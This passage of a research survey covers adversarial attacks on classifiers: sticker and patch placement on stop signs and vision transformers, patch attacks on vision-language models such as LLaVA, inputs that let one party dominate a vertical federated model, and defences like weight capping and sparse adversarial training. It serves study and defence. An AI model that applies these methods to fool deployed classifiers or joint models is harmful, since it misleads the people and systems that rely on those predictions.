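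Training with patches also reduces the number of places where an attack works. Rao and colleagues mapped where patches ended up after 1,000 restarts. Nearly every allowed position worked against the ordinary network, but only certain positions worked against the networks trained with patches.

### Finding weak areas with a sparse perturbation

Eykholt and colleagues used a different method to decide where to put stickers on a stop sign. They first computed a perturbation over the whole face of the sign with an ℓ1 penalty. This penalty favours large changes in a few places over small changes everywhere, so the result suggests where the classifier is weakest. They then placed a mask over those areas and computed a new perturbation inside it with an ℓ2 penalty.

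In both stages, the attack minimises

λ‖M ⊙ δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M ⊙ δ)), y* ) ]

The first term limits the size of the perturbation, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the target class y* over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some of these are real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and the others are digitally altered copies. Tᵢ applies the same geometric changes to the perturbation as to the sign.

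The final attack used black and white stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit 45". It succeeded at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in stationary tests from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the sampled frames filmed from a moving car. Against a second classifier, with a different speed limit as the target, it succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

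These results show that the stickers worked, but not that they worked because of where they were placed. Eykholt and colleagues report that the mask's position affected the attack, but they give no success rates for stickers elsewhere on the sign. The ℓ1 map may also overstate how much location matters. In later experiments with capped ℓ1 attacks, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat found that changes could usually be spread over many more features with little loss of success.

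A sticker stays in the same place on the sign, but its position in the image depends on how the system crops the photograph. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their images by hand. With partly random crops, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 100% to an average of 70% on the first classifier, and from 80% to 60% on the second.

### How can a patch in the corner decide the class?

A patch can fool a classifier without covering the object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised each patch for one image and one position near a corner, away from the main object. The patches covered 2% of the image and made the Inception v3 network misclassify it in 98% of trials and choose the target class in 91%. Moving such a patch by one pixel restored the original prediction.

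Those patches could take values outside the valid range for pixels, which no printer or image file can reproduce. Karmon and colleagues also trained patches with valid colours to work across images and positions, and these produced the target class 74% of the time. Success depended heavily on the target. On photographs of bananas, the patches produced "baseball" 98% of the time but "volcano" only 6%.

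A patch far from the object can work partly because many convolutional networks average features across the image before classifying it. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs a 7 × 7 grid of features, and the network averages the 49 positions before a linear layer computes the logits. Because that layer is linear, each logit is the average of the logits that the positions would give separately, with a corner weighted the same as the centre.

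For example, suppose 45 positions each favour "dog" over "toaster" by 2. A patch that affects only the other four can still change the prediction if it makes them favour "toaster" by more than 22.5 on average. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that a gradient attack flipped particular positions instead of shifting them all evenly.

A patch can also affect positions some distance away, because each position's receptive field, the part of the image that influences it, is much larger than one square of the grid. A patch beside a dog can therefore alter the features computed for the dog.

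Vision transformers combine information differently. They divide the image into square tiles, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects the information used for the prediction. In each attention step, a token with query q takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weight on token m is

exp(q·kₘ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

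where kₘ is token m's key, d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all tokens. This formula contains no distance, so a tile in the corner can influence the class token directly.

A transformer exponentiates its attention scores, so one tile can take most of the weight. With 196 tiles and a class token, equal scores give each token about 0.5%. If a patch raises its tile's score by 7, that tile's weight rises to about 85%. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes patch attacks on transformers this way. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect on an object detector, where a patch moved one key towards the cluster of queries and so drew attention from all of them.

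### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that a patch made for one tile of a transformer's input remains highly effective on another tile of the same image, but only if it lines up exactly with the grid of tiles. By contrast, a patch made for one position on a ResNet hardly ever works at another, according to the thesis *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023).

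A real sticker is hard to align exactly. With 16 × 16 tiles, a patch shifted at random by whole pixels has a 1 in 256 chance of staying aligned. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that a shift of one pixel can greatly reduce success, and proposes patches that don't need alignment.

It is less clear whether transformers are more vulnerable overall. The 2021 and 2023 papers describe them as more vulnerable to adversarial patches than comparable convolutional networks, though more resistant to natural damage in one part of the image. But *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) warns that early robustness comparisons often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a comparison by Bai and colleagues that matched model size and training and found indistinguishable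 robustness, including against one kind of patch. Transformers may still be more vulnerable to attacks aligned with their tiles, so a fair test has to match the positions of the attacks as well as the training.

### Does ordinary adversarial training help?

Training on small changes to the whole image gives some protection against patches. In Kimhi and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, it lowered the success rate of the large guitar patch at random positions from 32% to 24%, and of the large plate patch only from 39% to 36%. Placement still mattered after this training, because covering the object raised the rates to 30% and 39%. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) found this kind of training much less effective against stickers and printed eyeglass frames than training designed for physical attacks.

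### Placement in vision-language models

*InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three kinds of model that combine images and text: CLIP, used as a classifier; BLIP-2, which wrote captions; and LLaVA-1.5, which answered yes-or-no questions. The adversary wanted each model to report a giraffe in synthetic infrared images that contained none.

The attack tries up to five random positions, optimising a patch for ten steps at each. If none succeeds, it continues at the most promising position for up to 290 more steps. The comparison attack spends up to 300 steps at one random position.

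| Attack | CLIP | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the image, one random position | 88.5% | 75.7% | 99.9% |
| 5% of the image, position search | 95.2% | 86.0% | 100% |
| 3% of the image, position search | 92.7% | 76.7% | 100% |

On CLIP and BLIP-2, a patch covering 3% of the image and placed by a position search did at least as well as a randomly placed patch covering 5%. A short search therefore helped at least as much as making the patch about two thirds larger. The search used up to 13% more steps and had five fresh starts, which may explain some of the gain. But it tried at most five of about 30,000 positions, so a better search might gain more.

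Other recent attacks choose the position before optimising the content. *InfraQR* (2026) pastes a plain grey square at several places along the edge of the image and keeps the position where the square most reduces the image's similarity to the correct label. This requires no gradients, but as with other masking methods, the chosen position may not be the best one for an optimised patch. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that placement guided by Grad-CAM works better than central or random placement.

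*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* describes an attack that can try several patch positions, starting with the most sensitive square of the image. It replaces that square with noise, adjusts the noise by querying the model, and moves on to the next square only if it hasn't succeeded.

### When does placement add little?

Placement can't add much when a patch already works almost everywhere, as on LLaVA-1.5 and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Karmon and colleagues' strongest patches, which again used impossible pixel values, gave the target class at least 90% probability at 83% of positions on average. Content was essential in Hu and colleagues' tests, where unoptimised grey patches never produced a giraffe, whether at random positions or in the centre.

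Fendley and colleagues tested placement on ResNet-50, using patches trained for 100 target classes. They put each patch on the area with the highest gradient-based saliency, on the area with the lowest, or at random. High-saliency areas gave a slight advantage that was not statistically significant. Using the same placement rule in training and testing mattered more.

This is consistent with the large gap that Kimhi and colleagues found between random and best positions on the same type of network. A saliency map may be a poor way to find the best positions, as covering the object was. The experiments also measured different things, since Fendley and colleagues wanted the classifier to output a particular wrong class, while Kimhi and colleagues accepted any wrong class.

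The patch's size had a much clearer effect than its position in Fendley and colleagues' experiments. Success dropped sharply when the patch's sides were less than 30% as long as the image's, which is about 9% of the image's area. An adversary who can't find the best position may therefore do better by using a larger patch or moving it closer to the camera.

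## What can an adversary do with one sensor, one party's data or one group of features?

An adversary can put a patch almost anywhere in an image, but many systems are designed so that features come in fixed blocks, and the adversary's only choice of location is which blocks to take over. Someone who takes over a car's camera controls every pixel it sends but none of the readings from the lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A company that supplies some of the fields in a customer's record controls only those fields.

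### Predicting jointly from divided data

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different features of the same people train and use a classifier together without showing each other their raw data. For example, a bank with transaction records and a payment company with data about the customer's behaviour and devices can jointly score a card transaction for fraud.

Each party runs a bottom model, a small network that turns its features into a list of numbers called an embedding. A coordinator joins the embeddings, and a top model computes the prediction from them. The simplest version is logistic regression split between two parties:

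probability = σ(w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Each party computes its own weighted sum, and the coordinator adds the two together.

No party sees the others' features, so false data are hard to notice. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* that existing systems cannot check whether a party computed its share of a prediction honestly.

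### Inputs that dominate the other party

One party can sometimes submit an input that makes the others' data nearly irrelevant to the prediction. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call this an adversarial dominating input (ADI). While an ordinary adversarial example has to change the prediction for only one record, an ADI has to produce the adversary's chosen class when combined with at least 95% of the other party's normal inputs, or 99% in a stricter version of the test.

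Suppose a lender and a bank jointly predict whether a customer has good credit, and the bank's weighted sum ranges from −3 to 3. If the lender's sum is 0, the probability of good credit ranges from 5% to 95%, depending on the bank's data. If the lender raises its sum to 6, the probability ranges from 95% to 99.99%, and the bank's data cannot change the decision.

Pang and colleagues prove that ADIs exist in split logistic regression and in a simple split neural network if the adversary can change its features without limit and those features have some weight. The adversary can then make its sum as large as it likes. If the adversary's changes are limited, an ADI may not exist. For example, a lender whose sum can never exceed 2 cannot override the bank's strongest objections.

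An ADI resembles an abductive explanation (AXp), a set of features that guarantees a prediction when held fixed. In an ADI, the adversary controls those features, and the guarantee is weaker because it covers most of the other party's usual data rather than every possible input.

### How common dominating inputs are

Pang and colleagues divided the features of six datasets between two parties. The table shows the share of the adversary's inputs that dominated the other party at the 95% threshold. A black-box attack produced the crafted inputs and could change each feature only within a limit set by that feature's variance in normal data.

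| Dataset | What the adversary holds | Normal inputs | Random inputs | Crafted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 13 of 23 fields | 25.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle shapes | 9 of 18 measurements | 0.9% | 10.5% | 87.1% |
| Web photographs with text | the image features | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| MNIST digits | half of each image | 0.9% | 0% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | half of each image | 2.6% | 0% | 91.3% |
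| Questions about images | the image | 0.8% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

(In the last row, an image counts only if it fixes the answer to every question asked about it, typically 3 to 10 questions.)

Dominating inputs were rare among normal inputs but much more common among those an adversary crafted, except on the credit data. The credit results are weak evidence because random inputs did almost as well as crafted ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, many of these inputs merely look dominant because the prediction would have been the same anyway.

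Ordinary adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method dominated in only 3.4% of cases on average. Dominating means overriding nearly every record the other party might supply, which is much harder than changing the prediction for one record. A single party may still often manage the easier task.

On CIFAR-10, the adversary's input is 10,752 numbers that a network computes from half of the photograph. A dishonest company could send any numbers it liked, but someone who can only alter the photograph might not find a picture that produces the numbers they need. The 91.3% figure therefore applies to an adversary who controls a party's computation, and is weaker evidence about one who controls only its data.

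Some ADIs for digits combined with the other party's half to form a readable digit, and the classifier still gave the adversary's class. A person checking whether the two halves fit together might not notice this attack.

### How Pang and colleagues found them

One method simulates a real adversary, who searches for a single change that works against a small sample of the other party's inputs. The search raises the score of the chosen class and makes the output less sensitive to the other party's features. In the main experiments, the sample had 20 inputs, which an adversary might get by conspiring with a few customers whose records the other party holds.

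Twenty are enough because the changes needed for different records point in similar directions. For digits, combinations of five directions dominated more than 80% of the other party's inputs, and combinations of ten dominated nearly 90%. This fits Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis of gradient directions.

Keeping the sample secret helps only partly. When the adversary knew only the range of each of the other party's features, the success rate fell from 33.9% to 15.5% on digits and from 91.3% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10. It barely changed on the credit data. The attack fails if the adversary knows nothing about the other party's data.

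The second method is a test for developers, based on fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to look for faults. The parties cooperate, and the honest party shares a single number that measures how sensitive the output is to that party's features. The test keeps any altered input that lowers this number and alters it further. It found 2,320 ADIs in 92 hours. This total shows that ADIs are easy to find, but it isn't an estimate of how many exist, because it depends on the number of starting inputs and the running time.

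### Does it help to divide the features evenly?

Pang and colleagues also varied how many of the 28 columns of each digit image each party received. The table shows how often normal inputs dominated without any attack, simply because of how the columns were divided.

| Columns held by party A | Party A's inputs that dominate | Party B's inputs that dominate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (29%) | 0% | 94.3% | 97.6% |
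| 11 (39%) | 0% | 20.5% | 97.8% |
| 14 (50%) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| 16 (57%) | 5.8% | 0% | 98.0% |
| 18 (64%) | 50.4% | 0% | 98.2% |
| 19 (68%) | 72.4% | 0% | 97.6% |

With three extra columns, party A rose from 5.8% to 72.4%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not discover that one party's data had stopped mattering. The rise was sharp partly because the outer columns of the digit images are mostly blank, so a party with 68% of the columns holds more than 68% of the useful pixels. On CIFAR-10, where the edges contain more information, the same share led to 36.2%.

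Pang and colleagues conclude that parties should hold similar numbers of features. This mainly guards against accidental dominance, since a white-box adversary could still turn 34.5% of its digit inputs and 98.9% of its CIFAR-10 inputs into ADIs with an even split. By the linear formula, dominance depends on how far a party can move the score, which depends on the weights and ranges of its features as well as their number.

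Adding parties reduces the adversary's share of the features and does more to limit deliberate attacks. With five parties, the proportion of the adversary's inputs that became dominant fell to 3.2% on digits, but only to 49.3% on CIFAR-10, where the adversary held one fifth of the features.

Ordinary adversarial training barely lowered the attack's success rate on digits, from 34.5% to 33.4%, and the rate rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on the credit data. Retraining on known ADIs stopped 64% of them from working on digits and 94% on CIFAR-10, but it did so by giving the honest party more influence. If that party later turned dishonest, it could dominate more easily.

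Parties may have a financial reason to do this, since these systems often pay each party according to how much its data contribute. An ADI raised the adversary's share of the payment for a digit prediction from 43% to 83%, according to a sensitivity-based estimate.

### An honest record in training is no protection

More recent attacks assume a party that behaves honestly during training and cheats only when the system makes predictions. Huang and colleagues describe one in which a party adds the same fixed changes to its data and to its bottom model for every record. These changes cut the accuracy of joint predictions by 34.49% on average. Existing detectors caught only 29% of the tampered predictions because they look for the large statistical shifts that tampering with training tends to cause.

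*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) makes the same assumption about training, but the adversarial party aims for a particular wrong class. It plants nothing in the model beforehand, acts alone, and sends false embeddings only for the records it targets.

Huang and colleagues propose auditing predictions at random. Protected hardware recomputes a sample of the party's results, and any mismatch exposes the tampering. They report a 99.99% chance of detection once a party tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions. If every check is reliable and independent, the number of checks n must satisfy

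1 − (1 − 0.054)ⁿ ≥ 0.9999

which takes 166 checks. The same 166 checks would catch a party that tampers with 1% of predictions 81% of the time, and one that tampers with 0.1% only 15% of the time. Random audits therefore work well against a party that degrades the whole service, and poorly against one that wants a few fraudulent transactions approved.

The audit also compares digital fingerprints of the data with those of a stored copy. A match shows that the data haven't changed since the party stored them, but they may have been false from the start.

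### Choosing which parties to corrupt

An adversary who can take over several parties has to decide which ones. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied an outsider who intercepts the embeddings that parties send to the server. The adversary can corrupt only a few connections and change each number in those embeddings by a limited amount. The adversary doesn't know the models or the other parties' embeddings, but sees the predictions and can try each input up to 2,000 times.

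If the adversary can corrupt 3 of 10 parties, it has

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

subsets to choose from. With 3 of 28 parties, there are 3,276. The adversary could test them all, but success varies from one batch of inputs to the next, so it would have to test each subset several times and would waste most of its attacks on poor ones.

Yao and colleagues split the task into an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is to find the best change to the embeddings for a given subset, which the attack does by estimating gradients from the model's outputs. The outer problem is to choose the subset. They treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each subset is a machine, and its payout is the attack success rate on one batch.

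Thompson sampling is a standard way to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. For each subset, the adversary draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the subset's average success, with variance 1/(n + 1) after n tests. The adversary then attacks through the subset with the highest draw. Suppose one subset has averaged 0.5 over 24 tests and another 0.4 over 3 tests. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second subset gets the higher draw about 43% of the time. As the second subset is tested more, it will get the higher draw less often unless its average improves.

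With hundreds of subsets, this still wastes many rounds on poor ones. Yao and colleagues' version, E-TS, also tracks each subset's best result so far and averages that value over the subset's tests. If a subset's results are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, its best-so-far values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.43. If the leading well-tested subset has an average success of 0.6, E-TS leaves this subset out of the draw because 0.43 is lower.

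The search can exclude the best subset through bad luck early on, and it settled on a worse one in one test where the warm-up was too short. Yao and colleagues recommend a warm-up of two to five rounds per subset, which is 240 to 600 rounds for 120 subsets.

They prove that the expected number of rounds E-TS spends on a clearly inferior subset stays below a constant, however long the attack lasts. Their bound for plain Thompson sampling grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the constant for E-TS includes the term 4N/Δ², where N is the number of subsets and Δ is how far the subset's average success falls below the best one's. For 120 subsets and a gap of 0.1, this term alone is 48,000 rounds. The proof therefore guarantees little for attacks lasting a few hundred rounds, and the case for E-TS depends on experiments.

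### How much does the choice of parties matter?

Yao and colleagues tested six datasets, including tables, images and film reviews, with 6 to 10 parties each. Targeted attacks with E-TS succeeded 38% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. Plain Thompson sampling and E-TS both approached the success rate of the best fixed subset, but E-TS did so sooner. Choosing subsets at random gave steady but lower success, and a poorly chosen fixed subset also did worse. They call the gap between the best subset and others significant, but show it in graphs without stating its size.

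E-TS kept its lead when there were 120, 378, 560 and 3,276 subsets of image strips to choose from. With more than 11,000 subsets, the comparison used random numbers in place of real attacks, so it tests only the search method.

In one experiment, seven parties each held a strip of a clothing photograph, and the adversary could corrupt two of them. The E-TS algorithm settled on parties 1 and 7, out of 21 possible pairs, after about 140 rounds. If the parties are numbered in order across the picture, these two hold the outermost strips, so the best strips to control are not always in the middle of the object.

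Searching gives the adversary no more power than already knowing the best subset would. A defender should therefore test the system against that subset. With access to the whole model, the defender can find it by attacking through all 120 subsets and comparing the results.

The adversary's search takes far more work. At 128 images per round and up to 2,000 queries per image, a warm-up of 240 rounds could take 61 million queries. The system in these experiments allows repeated queries so that it can recover from lost messages. A stricter limit on queries would make it harder both to find the best subset and to attack through it.

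### Tampering with some of a set of devices

Networks of sensors often combine many similar readings into one decision. *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 connected devices reporting to a fusion centre. The centre used a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to choose between two classes. The adversary saw only the readings of the devices it controlled and the centre's past decisions.

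An adversary controlling 8 of the 20 devices, or 40% of the input, changed the centre's decision in 83% of the rounds it chose to attack. It first trained its own model to predict the centre's decision, then used that model's confidence to decide when to attack. Luo and colleagues describe this timing rule inconsistently, but they explain the results by saying that the attack works best when the honest devices' readings are ambiguous.

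Timing matters because the share of devices an adversary needs can vary widely from one decision to the next, even in the same system. In a simple majority vote, for example, changing two votes from the majority side reverses an 11 to 9 split, but reversing an 18 to 2 split requires changing nine.

The 83% also depends on how selective the adversary is. With a slightly higher confidence threshold, success with eight devices fell to 72%. If an adversary attacked in one round out of ten and succeeded 83% of the time, it would change about 8% of all decisions. That could be serious if the adversary chose the rounds that mattered most, but the simulated adversary chose rounds by uncertainty. The readings were also artificial, drawn from normal distributions with different settings for each device, so the 83% is a poor guide to any real network.

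### When the blocks are different kinds of sensor

A camera and a lidar differ from each other more than 20 similar devices do, so a designer may hope that each will compensate for the other's failures. They can do so only if the model keeps using one sensor when the other sends misleading data.

Nearly equal influence on ordinary data doesn't show that one input can check the other under attack. For a model that answers questions about images, Pang and colleagues estimated each input's influence by swapping it for another from the dataset and seeing how the answer changed. With normal inputs, the image had 51% of the influence and the question 49%. With a dominating image, the image had 100%.

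Only about one image in nine could become dominant in this way. That rate doesn't apply to vehicles, because a question is a very different input from a lidar scan. A direct test would attack the camera alone, then the lidar alone, and measure how much the prediction still depends on the untouched sensor.

### Features tied to a function

An adversary may control a field without being able to set it freely, because network traffic has to keep working after the change. Suppose a connection has three packets of 100, 200 and 300 bytes, and the sender can pad packets but not shorten them. The classifier reads the mean length (200), the standard deviation (82) and the maximum (300).

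An attack that treats the mean, standard deviation and maximum of packet length as three separate features might set the mean to 250 bytes and the standard deviation to 120 while leaving the maximum at 300. No connection can have these values, because if no packet is longer than 300 bytes, a mean of 250 limits the standard deviation to about 71. A control mask with a one for each of the three features therefore overstates what the sender can do.

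A sensitivity score is more realistic if it measures actions instead of fields. Adding one byte to packet i changes the margin by approximately

g_mean/3 + g_sd·(xᵢ − mean)/(3·sd) + g_max (for the longest packet only)

where each g is the margin's slope for that field. Padding the shortest packet raises the mean by 0.33 per byte but lowers the standard deviation by 0.41. Padding the longest raises both, along with the maximum. If the classifier's margin falls as the mean and the standard deviation rise, the two effects of padding the shortest packet work against each other, and control of that packet may be worth little even though both fields have steep slopes.

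The same issue arises with malware classifiers, because changing an instruction in a program file may break the program. A classifier that puts a large weight on bytes the program never uses is therefore easier to attack than one that puts the same weight on instructions, even if a gradient map shows the two regions as equally sensitive.

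## How do defenders use what is known about sensitive regions?

When a classifier relies heavily on a few features, a defender can limit their weight, remove them, train the classifier on attacks that exploit them, or look for tampering each time the classifier runs.

### Spreading the weight over more features

Suppose a linear classifier reads five features, each +1 or −1, and the sign of their weighted sum decides between two equally common classes. Feature 1 points to the correct class for 97% of inputs, and each of the other four does so for 70%, independently. The most accurate rule is to follow feature 1 alone. The weights (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) do this, because the other four weights add up to only 4, but an adversary who can flip feature 1 can then make the classifier wrong on every input.

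The table shows what happens when the defender caps the largest weight at 3 or at 1.

| Weights | Flips needed when all five features agree | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy after the worst single flip | Accuracy after the worst two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 96.9% | 23.3% | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 90.8% | 63.9% | 23.3% |

The looser cap reduces accuracy by almost nothing but protects fewer than a quarter of inputs against a single flip. The tighter cap protects far more inputs and lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

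If a defender caps every weight at c, one flip lowers the score by at most 2c, so the adversary needs at least score/(2c) flips. Capping the weights also lowers the score (from 9 to 7 to 5 when all the features agree), so a cap one-fifth as large only triples the number of flips needed.

Spreading the weights evenly across features doesn't help against an adversary who can change every feature slightly. For a linear classifier, the ℓ∞ budget the adversary needs to reach the decision boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. When all five features agree, this ratio is 1 for all three classifiers.

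### Training against the worst deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a linear classifier for the worst case in which up to K features of any input are set to zero. The training itself determined how widely to spread the weight across features.

An ordinary support vector machine penalises each training example by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class. The most harmful deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, so the loss becomes

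max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + the sum of the K largest values of y·wⱼ·xⱼ)

This minimisation is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. It has roughly one variable for every feature of every training example, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand features and a thousand examples.

They tested the method on 12 pairs of easily confused digits, with 50 training images per digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at test time. As they deleted more pixels, its error rate rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. On a spam dataset with 185 terms, it also did better when they deleted up to 20 terms. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

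These tests are easier than a real attack. Globerson and Roweis deleted test features at random, and they chose K using held-out examples with the same number of deletions, a number a defender wouldn't know in advance. The best K for telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels deleted was only 25.

Deleting a feature is also a weaker attack than changing its value freely. When all five features of the toy classifier agree and the weights are (5, 1, 1, 1, 1), deleting feature 1 leaves a score of 4, so the prediction stays the same. Flipping feature 1 instead lowers the score to −1, which changes the prediction.

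Globerson and Roweis also considered a version in which the same K features disappear from every input, as when a sensor breaks. This version is less pessimistic, but they could solve it efficiently only when there were few enough sets of K features to try them all.

### Capping the weights of a malware detector

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) directly capped the weights in Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin uses a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages, and classifies the app with a linear support vector machine. The secure version, Sec-SVM, keeps the usual training objective but adds a lower and an upper limit for every weight.

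An adversary had to change about 15 features to cut Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, compared with 2 for the original classifier. Demontis and colleagues report that, without an attack, Sec-SVM's detection was only slightly worse than the original's.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes an independent implementation that clips the weights during training. It attributes the small loss in performance to support vector machines' tendency to overemphasise some features. If so, much of the weight that a cap removes wasn't improving accuracy, as with the looser cap in the toy example.

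The defender still has to choose the limits, which depend on the application, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes. The number of changed features is also an imperfect measure of effort. If one piece of added code switches on ten features, an attacker may need only two actions to make 15 changes.

### Removing features that are easy to alter

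A defender can go further and drop a feature entirely. In the toy example, suppose the defender drops feature 1 because an adversary can easily change it. A majority vote of the other four, with ties broken at random, classifies 78.4% of inputs correctly, whether or not anyone tampers with feature 1.

If feature 1 keeps the same weight as the others, accuracy is 90.8% without an attack and 65.2% when the adversary always sets that feature to the wrong value. Dropping it is therefore better only if the adversary alters it in about half of all inputs or more. Removing informative features sacrifices a lot of accuracy to protect against rare attacks. It can also leave the classifier with little information. In the corrected CIC-IDS2017 network data, the defender would discard more than half of each record.

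In *Less is More*, Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021) select features separately for each image rather than choosing them permanently. The features are activations, the numbers that a network's second-to-last layer outputs. The method sets to zero the activations that change most under a small perturbation.

During training, the method can compare an attacked image with the clean original. At test time there is no original, so it makes a substitute:

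1. Start from the image received, which may contain an attack.
2. Take small gradient steps that reduce the total size of the activations, because attacks tend to switch on extra ones. Ozfatura and colleagues call this a counter-adversarial attack.
3. Compare the activations before and after these steps, and set those that changed most to zero.
4. Classify the image from the remaining activations.

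On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack was 63.4%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy without an attack fell from 84.7% to 82.2%. The gain under attack was much smaller on CIFAR-100, from 23.9% to 28.6%.

The same idea reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 when the defender had access to the true original at test time. Real defenders don't have that access, but the result suggests that much of the remaining error comes from selecting the wrong activations.

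The unstable activations can also be informative. When Ozfatura and colleagues applied the selection to a network that hadn't trained with it, robust accuracy fell from 47.3% to 39.3%, even though the selection used the true original. The network had learned to rely on some of the removed activations.

The main results are weak evidence of security because they come from only one gradient attack, projected gradient descent. The method selects the activations that changed most, and this abrupt step has no useful gradient, so the attack may fail where a random search or an attack designed around the selection would succeed. Each activation can also depend on much of the image, so a defender can't tell from the method which pixels have become safer.

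### Training on sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu train networks on the sparse attacks they want to resist. For each batch of training images, they run 20 steps of sparse projected gradient descent, then adjust the network's weights to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, they look for the weights that minimise

the average over training images of max L(x + M ⊙ p, y)

where L is the loss, p holds a change for every pixel and the maximum is over all p and all masks M with at most k ones. They call this method sAT. A variant, sTRADES, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the output probabilities.

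The attack can change more pixels in training than in testing (120 compared with 20 for the CIFAR-10 networks). Without an attack, the sAT network is 84.5% accurate and the sTRADES network 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the most recent robust accuracies, which are 34.8% for sAT and 58.0% for sTRADES under its attack, GRS. Counting an image as broken if either GRS or the older ensemble succeeds lowers these to 31.9% and 56.3%. None of the nine networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks exceeds 11.1% by the same measure, so training against sparse attacks clearly helps.

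However, even the lower figure for sTRADES is probably too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked sTRADES through small square blocks and compared it with networks trained against blocks of the same shape.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Most pixels changed | Ordinary network | sTRADES, trained on free pixels | sTRADES, trained on these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 20 pixels | 20 | 0.0% | 61.7% | – |
| Two 3 × 3 blocks | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
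| One 5 × 5 block | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |

Two 3 × 3 blocks contain at most 18 pixels, so every attack in the second row is also a valid 20-pixel attack. If both tests used the same network and images, as the identical clean accuracy suggests, then the true robust accuracy against 20 free pixels can't be above 46.7%, and the free-pixel attacks must have missed many changes that would have succeeded.

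The gap is wider on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes. sAT kept 61.2% accuracy there against an attack on any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% against an attack on two 10 × 10 blocks, which also changes at most 200 pixels.

Zhong and Liu interpret the results for blocks as a failure to generalise to an unseen type of perturbation. The training attack also fell short, because these blocks lie within the budget that the networks trained against. One likely reason is that its search starts from scattered pixels and rarely assembles them into a block. The networks may then become robust to isolated odd pixels but remain sensitive to solid patches.

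### Why cheaper sparse training fails

Running 20 attack steps for every training update takes a lot of compute. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried one step instead. Robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The sAT network had learned to resist only the one-step attack. It classified 90.4% of images correctly under that attack and 77.5% with no attack. An attack that makes images easier to classify may be revealing the correct label, since its changes depend on that label.

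Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step attack's changes to test whether they were too large. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, yet the full ensemble caused every image to be misclassified. The ensemble also changed very different pixels from the one-step attack. The researchers conclude that the one-step attack's main fault was choosing poor locations, which explains why adjusting the size of the changes doesn't work here.

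Location also makes training unstable. A tiny change in the network's weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the best to attack, which makes the training gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues' bound on this jump grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. In the ℓ2 norm, two perturbations of 120 colour pixels each can be about 27 apart, compared with at most 1 under a typical ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 3.5 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

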